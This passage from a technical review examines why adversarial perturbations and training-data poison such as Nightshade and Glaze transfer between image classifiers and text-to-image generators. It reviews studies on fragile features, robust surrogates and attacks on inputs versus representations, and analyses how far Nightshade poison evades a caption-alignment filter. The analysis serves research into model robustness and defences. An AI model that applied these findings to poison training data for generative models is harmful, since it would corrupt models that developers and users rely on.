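A fragile feature meets the first condition but not the second. If two models rely on the same fragile feature, a perturbation that reverses it will mislead both.

To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 photographs until a classifier assigned each one a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the photographs with those classes. To a person, the new labels would have looked random. But a new classifier trained on these pictures recognised 63 per cent of ordinary test photographs, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing. They also trained five architectures on pictures altered to fool a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from the alterations were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's perturbations.

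So networks can learn something general from alterations that people barely notice, as feature-space poison requires. But a generator has to draw a picture, not just output a label as a classifier does. A pixel-space generator that learned to give dogs the fragile patterns of cats would still draw slightly grainy dogs. The theory therefore fits latent generators much better than it fits Nightshade's reported success on DeepFloyd, a pixel-space model.

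The patterns may also depend on what a model learns to do. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained other models on pictures that contained little besides a classifier's fragile features. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, a second classifier kept 65 per cent of the accuracy it would have reached with ordinary pictures. A simple classifier that used a diffusion model's features kept only 14 per cent. With pictures built from robust features, the figures were 88 and 86 per cent.

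Li and colleagues conclude that fragile features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training, which supports the idea that transfer needs a shared task. However, all the fragile features came from classifiers, so the experiment doesn't show whether two autoencoders or two diffusion models would share fragile features.

### Slightly robust surrogates

In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) ran the closest classifier equivalent of Nightshade's calculation. They altered one photograph, with a perturbation budget of 16, until its features in a ResNet-50 matched those of another, then compared the two photographs' features in other networks. In a separate attack, they altered photographs so that a classifier would assign them to a particular wrong category. They repeated both attacks with surrogates trained to resist small perturbations.

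In the table, a "slightly robust" surrogate is one trained against very small perturbations. Feature similarity is the cosine of the angle between the altered photograph's feature vector and the target's, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

| Victim | Chosen category, standard surrogate | Chosen category, slightly robust surrogate | Feature similarity, standard surrogate | Feature similarity, slightly robust surrogate |
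|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 78% | 84% | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Xception | 46% | 77% | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 40% | 69% | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| ViT | 4% | 33% | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11% | 0.53 | 0.59 |

EfficientNet-B4 assigned images to the attacker's category 40 per cent of the time, even though matching features on the standard surrogate left EfficientNet-B4's own features very different from the target's. Springer and colleagues infer that attacks from standard networks transfer through a slight overlap in features, or through a few very vulnerable features. Even a targeted attack that transfers is therefore weak evidence that two models share most of their features.

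CLIP shows the opposite combination, with a similarity of 0.53 and almost no successful attacks. Perhaps CLIP produces fairly similar features for any two photographs. The researchers don't give the similarity for unaltered pairs, so the change in similarity from one surrogate to another is more informative than the values themselves. That change is small for CLIP, so their conclusion that features transferred well to it seems too strong.

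Slightly robust surrogates improved transfer in every comparison. Attacks made with much more robust surrogates transferred worse, probably because those surrogates don't rely on fragile features that the victim models use. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) had proposed that robust features are more universal than fragile ones, and Springer and colleagues think their results support this.

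In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) explain the same pattern without universal features. They found that robust training makes a surrogate smoother but also makes its gradients less similar to the victim's. A little robustness helps because the gain in smoothness outweighs the loss of similarity, but with too much robustness the loss outweighs the gain. If they are right, attacks made on one surrogate can transfer better than attacks made on another, even when the first surrogate resembles the victim less.

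The paper is also relevant to Shan and colleagues' suggestion that SDXL is a good surrogate because a better model extracts more general features. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues trained classifiers on cropped, blended or otherwise modified pictures, the methods that produced the most accurate classifiers produced the worst surrogates. Nobody appears to have tested either explanation on the encoders of image generators. A natural first test would be to compute Nightshade images on Lee and colleagues' robust encoder and use them against an ordinary encoder.

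The attack method can matter as much as the choice of surrogate. In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) compared eight attacks built on one ResNet-50 and tested on one vision transformer. Success rates ranged from 16 to 71 per cent, even though the two models, and so their similarity, stayed the same. The most successful attack alters an image's latent in Stable Diffusion 1.5's autoencoder and then decodes it, which produces smoother changes than altering pixels directly. It penalises pixel changes above the budget rather than forbidding them, which may explain some of its lead. Without it, rates still ranged from 16 to 50 per cent, so a transfer rate is a poor measure of how alike two models are.

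### Altering inputs and altering representations

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, argue that attacks on a model's input can transfer, while attacks that directly change its internal representation generally can't. Their proof uses a network that computes features $\phi(x)$ and combines them with weights $w$:

$$f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)$$

A second network has features $\tilde\phi(x)=Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and weights $\tilde w=Q^\top w$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix, for example a rotation. The two matrices cancel, so both networks give the same output for every picture, and any change to a picture changes both outputs equally.

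Now suppose the attacker adds $\delta$ to the features instead. The first network's output changes by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second's by $w\cdot(Q\delta)$. These are equal for every $\delta$ only if $w^\top Q=w^\top$. If $Q$ is a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the strongest attack on the first network keeps, on average, this share of its effect on the second:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lvert\text{share}\rvert\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

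For a latent with 64 by 64 positions and four channels, $H$ is 16,384 and the share is about 0.6 per cent, with the wrong sign half the time.

The experiments largely agree with the proof. Gupta and colleagues trained ten classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Perturbations of the picture transferred between them, while perturbations of internal layers mostly didn't, though those at the first layer sometimes did. For language models, they optimised numbers that replace words as the model's input. These attacks failed on independently developed models but worked across 13 fine-tuned versions of one model. The internal features of these versions pointed in almost the same directions.

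They tested no image generators, and applying the result to Nightshade takes some care. Nightshade's objective concerns features, but the attacker changes pixels, so it is an attack on the input. Suppose that SDXL's encoder $E'$ were a rotated copy of Stable Diffusion 2's encoder $E$, so that $E'(x)=Q^{-1}E(x)$ for every picture. Rotations preserve distances, so:

$$\lVert E'(x+\delta)-E'(x^a)\rVert_2=\lVert E(x+\delta)-E(x^a)\rVert_2$$

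The altered dog would be exactly as close to the cat in both encoders, so Nightshade doesn't need the encoders to store the same information in the same channels. The negative half of the theory therefore gives no reason to expect it to fail. Nightshade does need the relation between the encoders to hold for altered pictures as well as ordinary ones. The invented encoders A and B agree on every ordinary picture but have no relation that also holds for altered ones.

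The theory is less clear when Gupta and colleagues extend it to vision-language models. They treat an image as an attack on the representation because a separate component translates it into features for the language model. By that reasoning, a poisoned photograph would also be an attack on the representation, since an encoder translates it before it reaches the denoising network. The theory would then predict that the poison won't transfer. If the prediction depends on which component counts as the start of the model, the theory can't settle whether a poison transfers between generators.

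A high score on CKA, one similarity measure, isn't enough to predict that an attack on a model's representations will transfer. CKA ignores rotations, and some independently developed language models had scores as high as 0.99 even though attacks on their representations mostly failed to transfer.

### Evidence from Nightshade's alignment filter

The results from Shan and colleagues' caption-checking filter are evidence against a feature space that all image models share. At a false alarm rate of 10 per cent, the filter caught 47 per cent of Nightshade's poison and 89 per cent of mislabelled poison. Of the pairs it flagged, 63 per cent were poison in the Nightshade test and 91 per cent in the mislabelling test. Removing the flagged pairs hardly weakened Nightshade, because about 159 of the 300 poison images for each concept remained.

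Precision is a poor guide to how the filter responds to the perturbation, because it depends on how much of the test data is poison. Combined with the other rates, the precision figures imply that poison made up about 27 per cent of the pairs in the Nightshade test and 53 per cent in the mislabelling test. The share of poison caught at a fixed false alarm rate is a better basis for comparing the two tests.

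On that measure, the filter did respond to Nightshade. If its scores are normally distributed with the same spread for clean and poisoned pairs, catching 47 per cent means the perturbations lowered the average score by 1.2 standard deviations, compared with 2.5 for mislabelling. Nightshade therefore had about half the effect of a completely wrong picture, which is more than Shan and colleagues suggest when they call its impact on alignment models limited.

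But a lower score may only mean that the photograph looks less like a dog. BLIP's captions for Nightshade's images usually still fitted the attacked concept, so models like BLIP probably don't recognise the altered dog as a cat. A tester could check this by measuring how well the altered photographs match the word "cat", and by running photographs with randomised perturbations through the same filter.

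If Shan and colleagues are right that the weak effect comes from a difference in training tasks, the claim of a shared feature space covers only models that learn to reconstruct pictures, not all image models. DeepFloyd doesn't fit even this narrower claim, because it has no autoencoder, yet poison from Stable Diffusion 2 reportedly corrupted it more often than it corrupted SDXL.

Attacks can also transfer between models built for different tasks. Wu and colleagues misled several captioning models with perturbations computed on eight other image encoders at once. Nightshade computes its poison with only one surrogate, which may partly explain its weak effect on the filter.

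### Rival explanations

More than one explanation of transfer may be correct, and different explanations may apply to different pairs of models. General damage is the easiest to distinguish from the others, because it shouldn't make the destination concept appear more often than it would by chance. The other four explanations are all compatible with cats appearing when a user asks for a dog, so telling them apart requires changing the victim model or the surrogate.

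| Explanation | Transfer should succeed | Transfer should fail | Published result that fits poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared encoder | On any model with the surrogate's encoder, whatever its denoising network | On models with a separately trained encoder or none | Nightshade transferred between Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL |
| Shared data | Between models trained on similar pictures, even with different architectures | Between models trained on very different pictures | Glaze worked when computed on an encoder trained only on celebrity faces |
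| Shared task | Between separately trained autoencoders | On captioning models, alignment filters and probably pixel-space generators | Nightshade's high success rate on DeepFloyd |
| General features | On every capable generator, and more often from better surrogates | Mainly from or to poorly trained models | DeepFloyd was no better a surrogate than Stable Diffusion 2 |
| General damage | On any model trained on enough altered pictures, even with randomised perturbations | When the altered pictures are few | Poisoning one concept in SDXL left distant concepts almost unharmed |
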